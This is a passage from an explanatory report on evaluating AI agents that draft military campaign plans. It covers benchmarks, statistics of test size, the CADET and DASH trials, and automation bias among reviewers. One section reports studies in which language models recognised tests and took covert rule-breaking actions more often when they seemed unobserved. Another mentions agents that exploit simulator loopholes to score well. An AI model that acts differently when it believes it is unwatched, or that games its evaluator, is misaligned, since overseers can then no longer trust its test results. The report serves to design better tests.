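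They report that this opponent raised the suppression rate, the share of runs in which the attack fails, by an average of 31.8 percent compared with a traditional rule-based opponent. Averages calculated from their tables show an increase of about 8 percent for plans by four general-purpose models and 39 percent for a separate set of seven plans. An appendix defines suppression rate differently, as hits divided by shots fired. A staff would have to resolve these discrepancies before using the figure to choose a plan.

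Huang and colleagues also compared three rankings of seven plans. The human experts swapped the simulator's top two plans but otherwise agreed with its ranking, while a language model that judged the written plans ranked four of the seven differently. However, the simulator is not an independent standard. It ranked Plan 7 last because the attack failed under concentrated fire, but a plan also called Plan 7 had the highest success rate against the same opponent in the fine-tuning test. If these are the same plan, the simulator's ranking depends heavily on the particular runs or on how the score weighs success against losses.

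Experts would still have to review the checker's rules, the simulated weapons, the opponent's tactics and the weights in the final score. Huang and colleagues leave expert review within the system to future work.

### Searching for the enemy's best reply

A plan that survives one enemy response may fail against another. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, built a benchmark to measure this. It contains 50 synthetic scenarios based on five templates, including maritime interdiction and humanitarian evacuation. Each plan gets a quality score *q* = 0.5*e* − 0.3*c* − 0.2*r*, where *e* is effectiveness, *c* is cost and *r* is risk. The friendly side's advantage is

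(*q*_friendly − *q*_enemy + 2) / 4

so 0.5 means that the two sides' plans score equally.

The friendly plans were kept fixed. When the enemy drew one response at random, the average advantage was 0.516 and the friendly side won 46 of 50 simplified battles. When the enemy drew eight responses and used the one with the highest score, the average advantage fell to 0.485 and the friendly side won 41. Drawing more responses would also make it more likely that planners see a threat to the reserve at Varra. If one enemy response in ten moves the guns forward to hit the reserve, the chance of seeing that move is 10 percent with one draw and 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57 percent with eight.

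Vidra and colleagues then tried a council of five agents with different specialities, such as manoeuvre and sustainment. Each agent proposed a friendly plan, and enemy agents attacked each proposal. An adjudicator picked the two best plans and added measures against the strongest attack. The council's average advantage was 0.509, but its enemy sampled only four responses per plan, so a fairer comparison is with the 0.490 that the original plans scored against four responses. The critiques changed which plans were selected, with a revised plan chosen in 76 percent of scenarios, but did not clearly make the plans harder to attack. The measured reduction in enemy pressure was only 0.002, with an interval that included zero.

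The "agents" in these tests were programs that sampled actions at random. The software includes a planner based on a language model, but the paper does not evaluate it, and no military experts checked the scores. The team did find one important fault, which was that a setting meant to change how a scenario was framed had no effect on the plans. They noticed it when a test of that setting showed a difference of exactly zero.

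### Using a second model as a critic

A language model can also check another model's plan for mistakes. It is cheaper than an officer and can read every draft, but it may overlook the same things as the planner. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or base architecture. The most accurate critic available may therefore make mistakes similar to the planner's.

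Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this among ten model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. For *n* judges with the same correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges as

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If two critics each miss 20 percent of faulty plans and their errors are independent, they would both miss the same 4 percent of faulty plans. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.21 × 0.2 × 0.8, or about 7.4 percent. The judges did not assess military plans, so the correlation between critics of campaign plans could be higher or lower.

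Using a different type of program may not help either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models made many of the same mistakes as the language models. Language models can also be weak opponents. In IFPV's tests on the easier map, one model's plans succeeded 67 percent of the time when the language model GLM-5 controlled the defence, but only 7 percent of the time against the simple opponent.

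A critic is more useful if it has information or tools that the planner lacked. If the planner and ten critics all read the same outdated position for the battery, every critic could approve the reserve's location, but a single program with the latest report would reject it. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. For planning, experts would have to supply those examples, including well-written but faulty plans.

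### Whether a rationale explains the choice

COA-GPT's instructions require each plan to begin with an overview explaining why the plan is feasible, acceptable and suitable. Because the model writes from beginning to end, it writes this overview before the orders to units. The overview may influence those orders, but it cannot be based on a check of them.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this reasoning faithful if the information that determines the answer passes through the written steps. In a common test, researchers add a misleading hint to a question. If the answer changes to match the hint and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer. At Varra, an old message praising a road junction could lead the model to put the reserve there, even if its rationale mentions only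 cover and travel time.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed on whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reviews studies in which models justified answers after the fact or corrected an error without changing the written steps that contained it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work showing that models may keep writing reasoning long after settling on an answer. It also cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs the written steps to perform the task. A worked calculation of distances to 20 guns may therefore be better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a paragraph about the commander's intent. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness also varies with the model and the task.

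An officer can test a rationale by changing the fact it relies on. Suppose the planner's stated rationale for putting the reserve at (27, 18) is that the point is beyond the battery's 30 km range. The officer changes the range to 40 km and generates the plan several more times, since the output can vary. If the reserve usually stays where it is, range probably did not determine its position. If it moves, range does affect the choice, but the old message about the junction may also affect it.

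## Testing learned behaviour before use

A corrected agent may handle the case an officer objected to and still fail on the next mission. Before a commander relies on the agent, the team needs to know how often its plans fail across all the missions it will work on. For the test to be fair, the team has to settle most of its design before seeing any results.

### Designing the test

The team first states the permitted use. It can start from the description of missions that guided the choice of training examples, then add the level of command, the staff tasks the agent will do and how much human review its plans will get. The tasks matter because a tool can do well on one and badly on another. Breaking Defense (2026) reports an example from an April 2026 exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center, an Army training site in Louisiana. Bell, whose brigade took part, did not find AI helpful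 for courses of action, but AI let the brigade send out a warning order, an early notice of the mission to subordinate units, in under half an hour.

A viable plan and a good plan need separate definitions. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2016) lists common errors in plans that staffs make by hand: leaving resources unused, assigning support from units that are out of range, and giving units more tasks than they can carry out. The last two can make a plan impossible, while unused resources only make it worse. Judges should therefore decide first whether a plan is viable, then grade it on the commander's criteria, such as losses, fuel and margin for delay. If they gave a single combined grade, a plan that overloads a ship could still pass because it scores well on other criteria.

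Test scenarios must be new to the agent and cover the conditions of its permitted use, including rare ones. Some should contain late, missing or false reports. War on the Rocks warns that an enemy could mislead a planning system with decoy formations and fake signals, without touching the software. A test with perfect information would not show how the agent copes with such deception.

The team also needs a human baseline from the people who would otherwise do the work, using the same information and their usual tools and time. A third group should plan with the agent's help, since a staff would use it that way. In *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025), ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protected a simulated site from intruders and other threats, with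 and without a language-model assistant. The assistant's suggestions were credible, but participants dealt with threats no better or faster with them, and the assistant distracted them, especially when many threats came at once. A test of the suggestions alone would have missed this problem. However, the task was tactical, the models date from 2024, and a study of ten people would probably detect only a large benefit.

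Judges should not know whether a person or an agent wrote each plan. All plans should therefore have the same format, and the team should assign them to judges at random. As in labelling, two judges should independently grade at least a sample of the plans.

The simulated enemy has to adapt, because a plan can beat a scripted enemy just by exploiting the script. In the benchmark by Vidra and colleagues, the same friendly plans did worse when the enemy searched for its best reply. Human plans used for comparison should face the same enemy as the agent's plans. In some runs, an officer who knows the enemy's methods should play the enemy.

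Finally, before testing starts, the team writes down how many plans it will test, which faults count as serious and how many serious faults it will accept. If it waits until the results are in, it will be tempted to reclassify a serious fault as minor so that the agent passes.

### How many plans a test needs

Suppose the pass mark is no serious faults in 300 plans. If the agent's true fault rate were 1 percent and the plans were independent, the chance of seeing no faults would be

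0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5 percent. A clean result therefore supports a fault rate below about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call the shortcut for this the rule of three, because the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of plans. Thirty clean plans would support only a rate below about 10 percent.

Good agents can also fail to meet this pass mark. An agent with a fault rate of 0.1 percent, a tenth of the limit, would produce at least one fault in 300 plans about a quarter of the time. The team could allow one fault and make the same claim, but it would then need to test 473 plans.

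Repeated attempts weaken the test. An agent with a 1 percent fault rate has a 5 percent chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten separate tests. The team should therefore report every attempt, including those by earlier versions that were no better. It also needs new scenarios after each failure, since developers will have studied the old ones.

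When some plans fail, the team can calculate a range for the true success rate. For a success rate *p* in *n* independent plans, one standard formula is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. If 97 of 100 plans are viable, the range runs from about 92 to 99 percent. If 29 of 30 are viable, the result also rounds to 97 percent, but the range runs from about 83 to 99 percent.

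All these figures assume that each plan is a separate trial. Suppose the 300 plans are 30 variants of each of ten scenarios, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.3. By the formula used earlier for judges who make similar errors, they are worth only

300 / (1 + 29 × 0.3) ≈ 31

independent plans, so a clean result supports a fault rate below roughly 9 percent. The team would have to estimate the correlation from earlier tests, because a test without faults gives no information about whether faults cluster.

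Three hundred separate campaign scenarios would take experts years to write and judge. At the operational level, a team will usually have to accept a weaker claim or limit the agent to a narrow part of the work. For example, the team could test the loading calculation on thousands of generated cases and the full plan on 30.

### CADET's blind test

In *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, Kott, Budd and colleagues (2016) describe an early blind test of their program, CADET. The program, whose development began in 1996, expands a commander's rough course of action into a schedule of up to 500 actions. Its developers wrote its rules by hand, so its scores cannot predict how a learned agent would perform, but the same test would work for one.

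Researchers tested CADET on five scenarios from US Army exercises, all brigade-sized attacks for which staffs had already written schedules. People familiar with such exercises estimated that each staff schedule had taken four or five officers three or four hours, or about 16 person-hours. CADET produced each of its schedules in under two minutes. A retired officer then spent about 20 minutes reviewing each one and changed no more than 2 to 3 percent of the entries.

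Each schedule appeared in two styles, making 20 packages in all. In one style, the researchers standardised the terms and corrected the spelling to make the schedule look computer-generated. The other had the inconsistent abbreviations and spelling errors of a human product. Nine judges, all field-grade Army or Marine officers and most on active duty, each received four randomly assigned packages, no two from the same scenario. They graded correctness and completeness from 1 to 10, with 5 as typical of current practice, and compared each plan with those they usually saw.

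CADET's plans scored 4.2 on average and the staffs' plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved time without loss of quality. CADET took 0.4 person-hours and the staffs took 16, a saving of about 40-fold, excluding the time needed to enter the commander's sketch.

The evidence on quality is weaker, because a small difference in a small sample does not show that two methods are equal. If the 36 reviews were split evenly between staffs and CADET, the standard error of the difference was about 2.0 × √(1/18 + 1/18) = 0.67. The true difference could plausibly range from 1.5 points in the staffs' favour to 1.1 in CADET's. To show that software is "no worse", a team must decide beforehand how large a loss would matter and collect enough reviews to rule it out.

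The format of the plans may have affected their scores more than whether CADET or a staff wrote them. The staffs' plans averaged 3.9 in their original style, which implies that the same plans averaged about 5 in the tidy, machine-like style. With about nine reviews of each version, that gap could be due to chance. But it is larger than the gap between CADET and the staffs, so if the test had compared untidy human plans with tidy machine plans, its results could have reflected neat formatting rather than better planning. Some judges also strongly disliked CADET's extra detail, apparently because they assumed staff officers had wasted time producing it.

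In a second experiment at Fort Leavenworth, eight officers planned with a set of tools that included CADET, and another eight planned by hand. The assisted team finished much faster, with products of similar quality. With one team on each side, the experiment can't separate the effect of the tools from differences between the teams.

### DASH 2 and its speed figures

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) are newer and involve more companies, but their published results are much less detailed. Software teams have about two weeks to build tools for air battle managers, who then use them in simulated combat in Las Vegas. The work is tactical and covers only a small part of what a campaign staff does.

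In DASH 2, in July 2025, the software had to match aircraft and weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, for a total of over 12,000. iHLS's *Human-AI Collaboration Tested to Improve Battlefield Decision-Making* less precisely reports 6,000 options from the two developers, and changes 30 times as many options to results 30 times as fast.

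Other accounts give different speed-ups because they measure different things. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the trials, says that people produced three options in about 16 minutes and software produced ten in about eight seconds. The reporter calculated the 400-fold figure from those numbers. The seven-fold figure in Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* comes from the first DASH, which involved a different task.

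| Published or implied figure | Trial | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| 7 times | DASH 1 | Speed of a staff's decisions |
| 30 times | DASH 2 | Number of options, not speed |
| 120 times | DASH 2 | 16 minutes with eight seconds, for a whole set of options |
| 400 times | DASH 2 | Time per option, since software produced ten and people three |
| Up to 90 percent faster | DASH 3 | Time to produce recommendations |

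Even the figure of 30 times as many options is hard to reconcile with the others. Claude's example gives about three times as many, while 6,000 options an hour is more than 500 times the human rate in that example. The Air Force may have counted options over a different period or from different teams.

Many of the software's options would not have worked. Claude told reporters that the errors were subtle, and The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* gives his example of software that chose an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud. According to the official account, the software was as accurate as people, and in one case a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Confirming that improvement would require testing the adjusted software on new problems, because the developers had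 already seen where it went wrong.

A moderate error rate is more serious when a tool produces many options. If it produces 300 for each problem and 70 percent are valid, a battle manager has 90 bad options to avoid. The thousands of options still amount to a small test, because they answer only about 20 problems and one missing factor, such as cloud, can make hundreds of them invalid at once.

### DASH 3

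In DASH 3, in September 2025, seven software teams worked with operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The task was to build battle courses of action, such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that 97 percent of the best system's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met that standard. The account says the software was up to 90 percent faster, but also that it took under a minute. A 90 percent cut from 19 minutes would leave nearly two minutes, so the figures probably refer to different tools or tasks.

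The reliability of the 97 percent figure is hard to judge because the published accounts omit the number of plans, the judges' identities and whether the judges knew which plans came from software. The figure is also the best score among several systems. Suppose six tools each submit 30 plans, and each plan has a 90 percent chance of being viable. Any one tool has an 18 percent chance of producing at least 29 viable plans, and the chance that at least one of the six does so is about 70 percent. A best score of 97 percent would therefore be unsurprising even if no tool were better than the others. A second test of the winner alone would remove the advantage of picking the highest of several scores.

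Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* adds details from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the work. The company whose tool scored 97 percent had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people had to remember it under deliberate time pressure. The problems were outside their normal training, the data were unclassified stand-ins for the figures they knew, and at least one participant had only two years' training. The people who scored 48 percent were therefore at a disadvantage, and an experienced joint staff with familiar data would probably do better.

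The simulation didn't fully include weather, so organisers introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. Cloud had caused errors in DASH 2, so weather should be one of the first things a follow-up test covers. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but this result also depends on how many plans they checked and how closely.

Even with these reservations, a gap of 49 points would be hard to explain by chance unless there were very few plans. Most likely, good software with well-prepared data can beat people who are unfamiliar with a problem and short of time. The result does not show how the tool would perform with a headquarters' untidy data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of producing an executable plan. If a system completed each step correctly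 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent, only about 67 percent of its plans (0.97¹³) would be free of errors.

### MASH and the 36 percent claim

In May 2026, the Air Force began testing several steps together in a trial called MASH. Tools from different companies identified possible actions against a target, matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and built courses of action around the matches. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now do five or six.

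The comparison mixes the effect of the software with that of a week's practice. The battle managers who used the tools also evaluated them, and developers sitting behind them changed the software in response to their comments. This is a good way to improve a tool but a weak way to test it, because the evaluators had helped to shape it. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed faster decisions. Neither account gives a viability rate. The Air Force held another DASH in July 2026, again on recommending actions and generating courses of action, according to U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026).

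Speed claims from companies can be even harder to check. A sponsored page from the contractor Scale AI advertises planning that is 36 percent faster. This figure is sometimes applied to mission analysis, the stage in which a staff works out what its orders require. No public study appears to report the result. To assess it, a buyer would need to know who planned, what they planned, whether the time included checking the software's work, and how good the plans were.

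A separate experiment on mission analysis does not produce the figure either. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared 14 students at the US Army Command and General Staff College with two students who used language-model agents. The larger group took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents, a 60 percent reduction in elapsed time. The larger group spent about 70 person-hours and the pair spent 4.

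The agents' briefing, however, was rated 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on maps and diagrams. Its mission statement was clearer than the students', but the briefing lacked risk assessments because the agents' instructions had gaps. Weist and Kepley, an instructor and a student at the college, do not say who gave the ratings or whether the raters knew which briefing the agents had produced. In an account published by the Modern War Institute, a brigade also reported that software extracted tasks and deadlines from a division's order faster than people and with fewer errors. Officers still had to validate the essential tasks and assumptions.

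### Plans no expert would have written

Blind judging works best when the judges know what a good plan looks like. It is less reliable for unusual plans, which are one of the main reasons to use a learned agent. Harradon, Golan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Course of Action Generation Using Neuro-symbolic Methods*, point to reinforcement learners that reached expert level in strategy games and found innovative strategies. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is easy to see whether a strange move worked, but a campaign plan usually has to be approved before anyone tries it.

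Suppose an agent proposes a plan for Varra that no officer had considered. A fast, empty, uncrewed ferry sails first and passes through the strait on day 1. The enemy mistakes the ferry for the start of the convoy and lays its mines behind it. Minesweepers clear the strait by day 3, just as the three cargo ships, which left on day 1, reach it. They unload on day 4 and bring their second loads on day 10. Including the 2,000 tonnes flown in, 11,000 tonnes are ashore at the deadline, compared with 6,500 under the staff's own air-and-sea plan after the enemy mined the strait.

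Experts may wrongly dismiss an unfamiliar method as a gimmick. While developing CADET, Ground and colleagues asked specialists how ground commanders would use drones. The specialists expected commanders to use them mainly to confirm what they already knew or suspected, but younger officers made drones a primary source of intelligence. The researchers attributed the mistaken forecast partly to older officers' experience of bad weather often grounding Army aircraft. A panel of only those older officers might have rejected a sound plan that relied on drones.

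Judges can also make the opposite mistake and accept a bad plan because it reads well. War on the Rocks notes that checking a polished recommendation is a different task from building one. Before grading a plan, judges could name the assumption it depends on most. For the ferry plan, the assumption is that the enemy will use up its mines on the first ship it sees. A judge who rejects the plan should name the step that would fail, so that others can check it.

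### Checking an unusual plan

A simulator used to get around the judges' habits has errors of its own, which an agent can exploit to score well. If the simulated enemy always lays every mine behind the first ship, the agent may have learned that script rather than a useful deception. The artificial commander that drove tanks over supposedly impassable ground had found a similar loophole.

A simulator may also share the judges' errors. CADET's developers began with the military analyst Trevor Dupuy's equations for combat losses, but the results did not match officers' expectations. Ground and colleagues changed the equations and coefficients to fit the estimates of expert panels. The officers may have been right, but after the change, agreement between the program and a panel of similar officers was no longer independent evidence. If both rejected the ferry plan, the program's result might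 only reflect the officers' judgement.

One remedy is to check the parts of a plan separately. A logistician can confirm that the ships could make both crossings by day 10, and a mine warfare officer can estimate how long clearing would take, even if neither likes the plan. These checks catch impossible steps, but they do not show whether the enemy would be lured as planned or whether the steps would work together.

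Varying the assumptions shows what the plan depends on:

| Assumption | Tonnes ashore by day 10 |
|---|---|
| The enemy lays all its mines behind the ferry, and clearing takes two days | 11,000 |
| Clearing takes three days | 6,500 |
| The enemy keeps some mines and lays them after the convoy's first crossing | 6,500 |
| The enemy ignores the ferry and lays its mines after the first crossing | 6,500 |

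The plan delivers 11,000 tonnes only if everything goes as planned, and a one-day delay in clearing reduces that by 4,500 tonnes because the second loads miss the deadline. But in each of these cases it delivers at least as much as the staff's own plan did when the enemy mined the strait. An expert who rejected the plan because its main result looked too good would have missed this. However, the team can vary only the assumptions it thinks of, and all four rows are based on the assumption that the ferry does not make the convoy easier to attack.

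Testing the agent in a second simulator with a different model of the enemy can show whether the result came from the first simulator's script. The test is most useful if another team built the second simulator from different data, since otherwise both may contain the same error, such as a wrong clearing time.

A red team, people who play the enemy and try to defeat the plan, can find problems that neither program contains. Its members might notice that the ferry rides too high in the water to be carrying cargo, or they might treat the ferry as a warning and aim missiles at the strait. They could also feed the agent false reports before it plans. A red team that defeats a plan has found a possible weakness, but a few games cannot show how likely the real enemy is to use it. If its members have read the whole plan, they know more than the enemy would. A fairer test would show them only what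 enemy sensors could detect, and let a second group look for weaknesses with full knowledge of the plan.

None of these methods can replace evidence from war, and war provides little of it. Gallitelli draws on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz to argue that purely mathematical models cannot capture war's uncertainty and friction, the many small things that go wrong. Even a real campaign shows only the result of the plan the commander chose. If the staff rejects the ferry plan and the convoy gets through, nobody learns whether the ferry would have delivered more. Repeated campaigns could in principle show which type of plan works better, but a staff would need about 90 comparable campaigns of each type to distinguish reliably between success rates of 70 and 50 percent.

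The commander can still use an unusual plan that passes these checks, especially if the staff can try part of it with few resources. They could send a ferry through the strait in an exercise, or early enough in the operation to change the plan if the enemy does not react. The staff should record the plan as tested under stated assumptions rather than as proven.

### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that the agent will plan the same way on a real mission. Language models may not, because they can sometimes recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish test transcripts from records of real use, drawing on 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92.

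Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. Models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. The experiments did not involve military planning, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the size of the effect on a planning agent is unknown. But a good test result could overstate how closely such an agent will follow its rules in use.

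A planning agent would have plenty of clues that it was being tested, because exercise orders often carry the word "exercise" in every heading, use invented country names and contain unusually complete data. A team can run each scenario in two versions, one with these clues and one that looks like a live mission, inside a closed system where no order can reach a real unit. If the agent makes 3 serious faults in 300 plans marked as exercises and 15 in 300 that look real, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the commander should rely on the higher figure.

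Equal results on both versions are reassuring but not conclusive, since the model may have recognised both as tests, or neither. Developers can search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down. As a further check, officers can review a random sample of live plans during the first months of supervised use, applying the test's definition of a serious fault, and compare the live fault rate with the rate in the test.

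## Reviewing plans in use and returning edits to training

A commander who accepts an agent after testing still needs officers to check its plans on each real mission. The check is worthwhile only if it is likely to get a faulty plan changed or rejected while there is still time to act. At Varra, ships that leave on day 0 deliver on days 3 and 9. If a review holds them for one day, the second delivery arrives on day 10 and still meets the deadline. If it holds them for two days, 4,500 tonnes arrive too late. The staff therefore has one day for the review, or less if anything else delays the ships.

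### A review that can change the plan

The reviewing officer's screen should start with the commander's objective and limits, then list the assumptions on which the plan depends, each with its source and the time of the latest report. The officer needs this information as well as the plan and its rationale. Each assumption should be specific enough to check, such as "strait clear, minesweeper report, 06:00 on day 0" rather than "sea route low risk".

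Officers should start with the assumptions that would reverse the choice if they were false. For the air-and-sea plan, these are that the strait is clear and that the airfield can stay open. Officers should also check simple calculations, however capable the model is. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, published in War on the Rocks, cites tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

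The screen should also show at least one alternative with a different main idea, because three sea-only plans with different sailing times give the officer little choice. It should include the best option the software discarded and the reason for discarding it.

Any reviewer should be able to reject a plan without first writing a better one. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a form and a call to a general, tired officers will approve the plan. A specialist, such as the mine warfare officer, should be able to put a hold on part of a plan. Only the commander should be able to lift the hold, and must give a written reason for doing so.

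The record should include the versions of the model, instructions and documents, the reports available at the time, the options on the screen, the time spent, and every edit and override with its reason. A War on the Rocks article about targeting illustrates the need for this record with a mistaken US strike in Kabul in 2021. A review could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed, but nobody can do that for software whose steps to a recommendation can't be traced.

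The Pentagon already requires similar records in software development. Under an instruction in force since September 2026, teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, and AI-written code counts as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction does not cover plans, but it would presumably apply to AI-written code inside a planning tool.

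### When there are more options than hours

In DASH 2, each vendor's software produced roughly 6,000 options. Reviewing that many at two minutes each would take 200 person-hours. Twenty-five officers could finish in an eight-hour day, but two minutes is only enough to read a summary. At 20 minutes an option, the review would take 2,000 person-hours.

Software can rank the options and show officers the best three, but it discards the other 5,997, so the ranking largely determines the choice. Suppose it scores each plan for a case in which the enemy mines the strait, giving one point per 100 tonnes ashore by day 10 and subtracting points for aircraft fuel. The sea-only plan scores 45. The air-and-sea plan scores 65 minus the fuel penalty, so it comes first if the penalty is 15 and falls behind if the penalty is 25. With the higher penalty, variants of the sea-only plan could fill all three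 places, and the commander would never see the air-and-sea plan chosen in the original example. The War on the Rocks article on targeting calls this a "triage trap".

Officers therefore need to review the ranking too. They can read its criteria, adjust the weights and see whether the top three change. They can also read a random sample of the discarded options. If they read 60 and find none better than the three on the screen, the rule of three puts the share of better options below about 5 percent, which could still be about 300 plans. The team can also put a sound plan written by experienced officers among the 6,000 and see whether it reaches the top three. If it doesn't, an expert should find out which criterion lowered its rank.

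### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to miss problems that software does not flag or to follow its wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both effects in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using students in a simulated flying task. All participants had accurate instruments, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, participants who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, participants followed it about 65 percent of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

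As an aid becomes more reliable, its remaining errors may do more harm. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment in which people matched friendly units to enemy targets using software that was right 60 or 80 percent of the time. Wrong advice reduced accuracy more at 80 percent reliability than at 60 percent, and more when the software recommended decisions than when it only organised information. This is a reason for a planning screen to show the distances and tonnages behind a recommendation, perhaps before the recommendation itself.

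Automation bias can increase as people first gain experience with AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little experience were the most likely to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A one-day course could therefore make reviewers trust AI more without making them better at finding errors.

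Time pressure also makes people rely more on software, which can help them. In *Automation Reliance under Time Pressure*, Rice and Keller (2009) found that people doing a visual search relied more on an automated aid when they had less time, and that this improved their performance. Relying on a good aid makes sense when there is no time to check it, but an officer in a hurry may rely on it just as heavily in the rare case where it is wrong.

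The participants in these studies were mostly students or members of the public making quick judgements, so the percentages cannot predict how often a staff would miss a fault in a campaign plan. The closest evidence from officers is anecdotal. In the 2025 Army War College game, players took thirty minutes to notice that Donovan's plan ignored resource limits. Another War on the Rocks article, about headquarters staffs, reports that an operator at DASH 3 called the software's output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners had to finish. The operator knew the tool was on trial, so the remark does not show how closely officers would check a tool they used every day.

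### Testing the remedies

Officers could form their own view before they see the agent's plan. In *The Impact of AI Errors in a Human-in-the-Loop Process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged simulated criminal cases with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. They were more accurate when they judged a case before seeing the system's advice.

People who make a decision before hearing a machine's recommendation can still defer to it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with a total of 558 participants. Each participant saw images briefly, decided whether a target was an enemy, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot's opinions were random, but participants reversed their decision about two-thirds of the time when it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent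 to about 50 percent. An officer who changes an initial judgement should therefore have to name the new fact or calculation that justifies the change.

A full plan takes too long to write for this purpose, but an officer could spend 15 minutes noting a route, the sailing dates and the greatest danger. Reviewers may dislike even that. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested interfaces that made 199 participants think before accepting AI advice. These interfaces reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective designs lowest. A team that chooses its review screen by user satisfaction could therefore pick one that encourages over-reliance.

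**Showing uncertainty.** Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had people predict incomes with an AI model's help. Displaying the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. A range that shows what the outcome depends on is probably more useful to a planner than a percentage. A planner who sees "11,000 tonnes if clearing takes two days, 6,500 if it takes three" knows to ask the minesweepers how long clearing will take.

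**Rotating reviewers.** The best evidence for rotation comes from the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth had young Royal Air Force men watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed roughly 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in the second. Reading a plan is more varied than watching a pointer, so attention may last longer, but no published experiment appears to have tested rotation for plan review. Officers should change over between plans, because a reviewer who takes over halfway through must work out what the first one has already checked. Rotation does not correct a mistaken belief that all the reviewers share.

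### Planted faults

A team can estimate how many genuine faults its reviewers miss by planting known faults in some plans. If officers find 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is 70 percent, and the formula used earlier for test results gives a range of about 48 to 85 percent. If they found 28 genuine faults over the same period, the likely total is 28/0.7 = 40, so they probably missed 12. Given the range in the detection rate, the number missed could be anywhere from 5 to 30.

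Knowing which types of fault officers catch also helps in dividing the checks between officers and software. If officers caught nine of ten loading errors but only five of ten outdated enemy reports, software could take over the loading check and free the officers to check the reports. The estimate of 12 holds only if the planted faults are about as hard to find as the genuine ones. For example, a tonnage with an extra zero is easier to spot than an unstated assumption.

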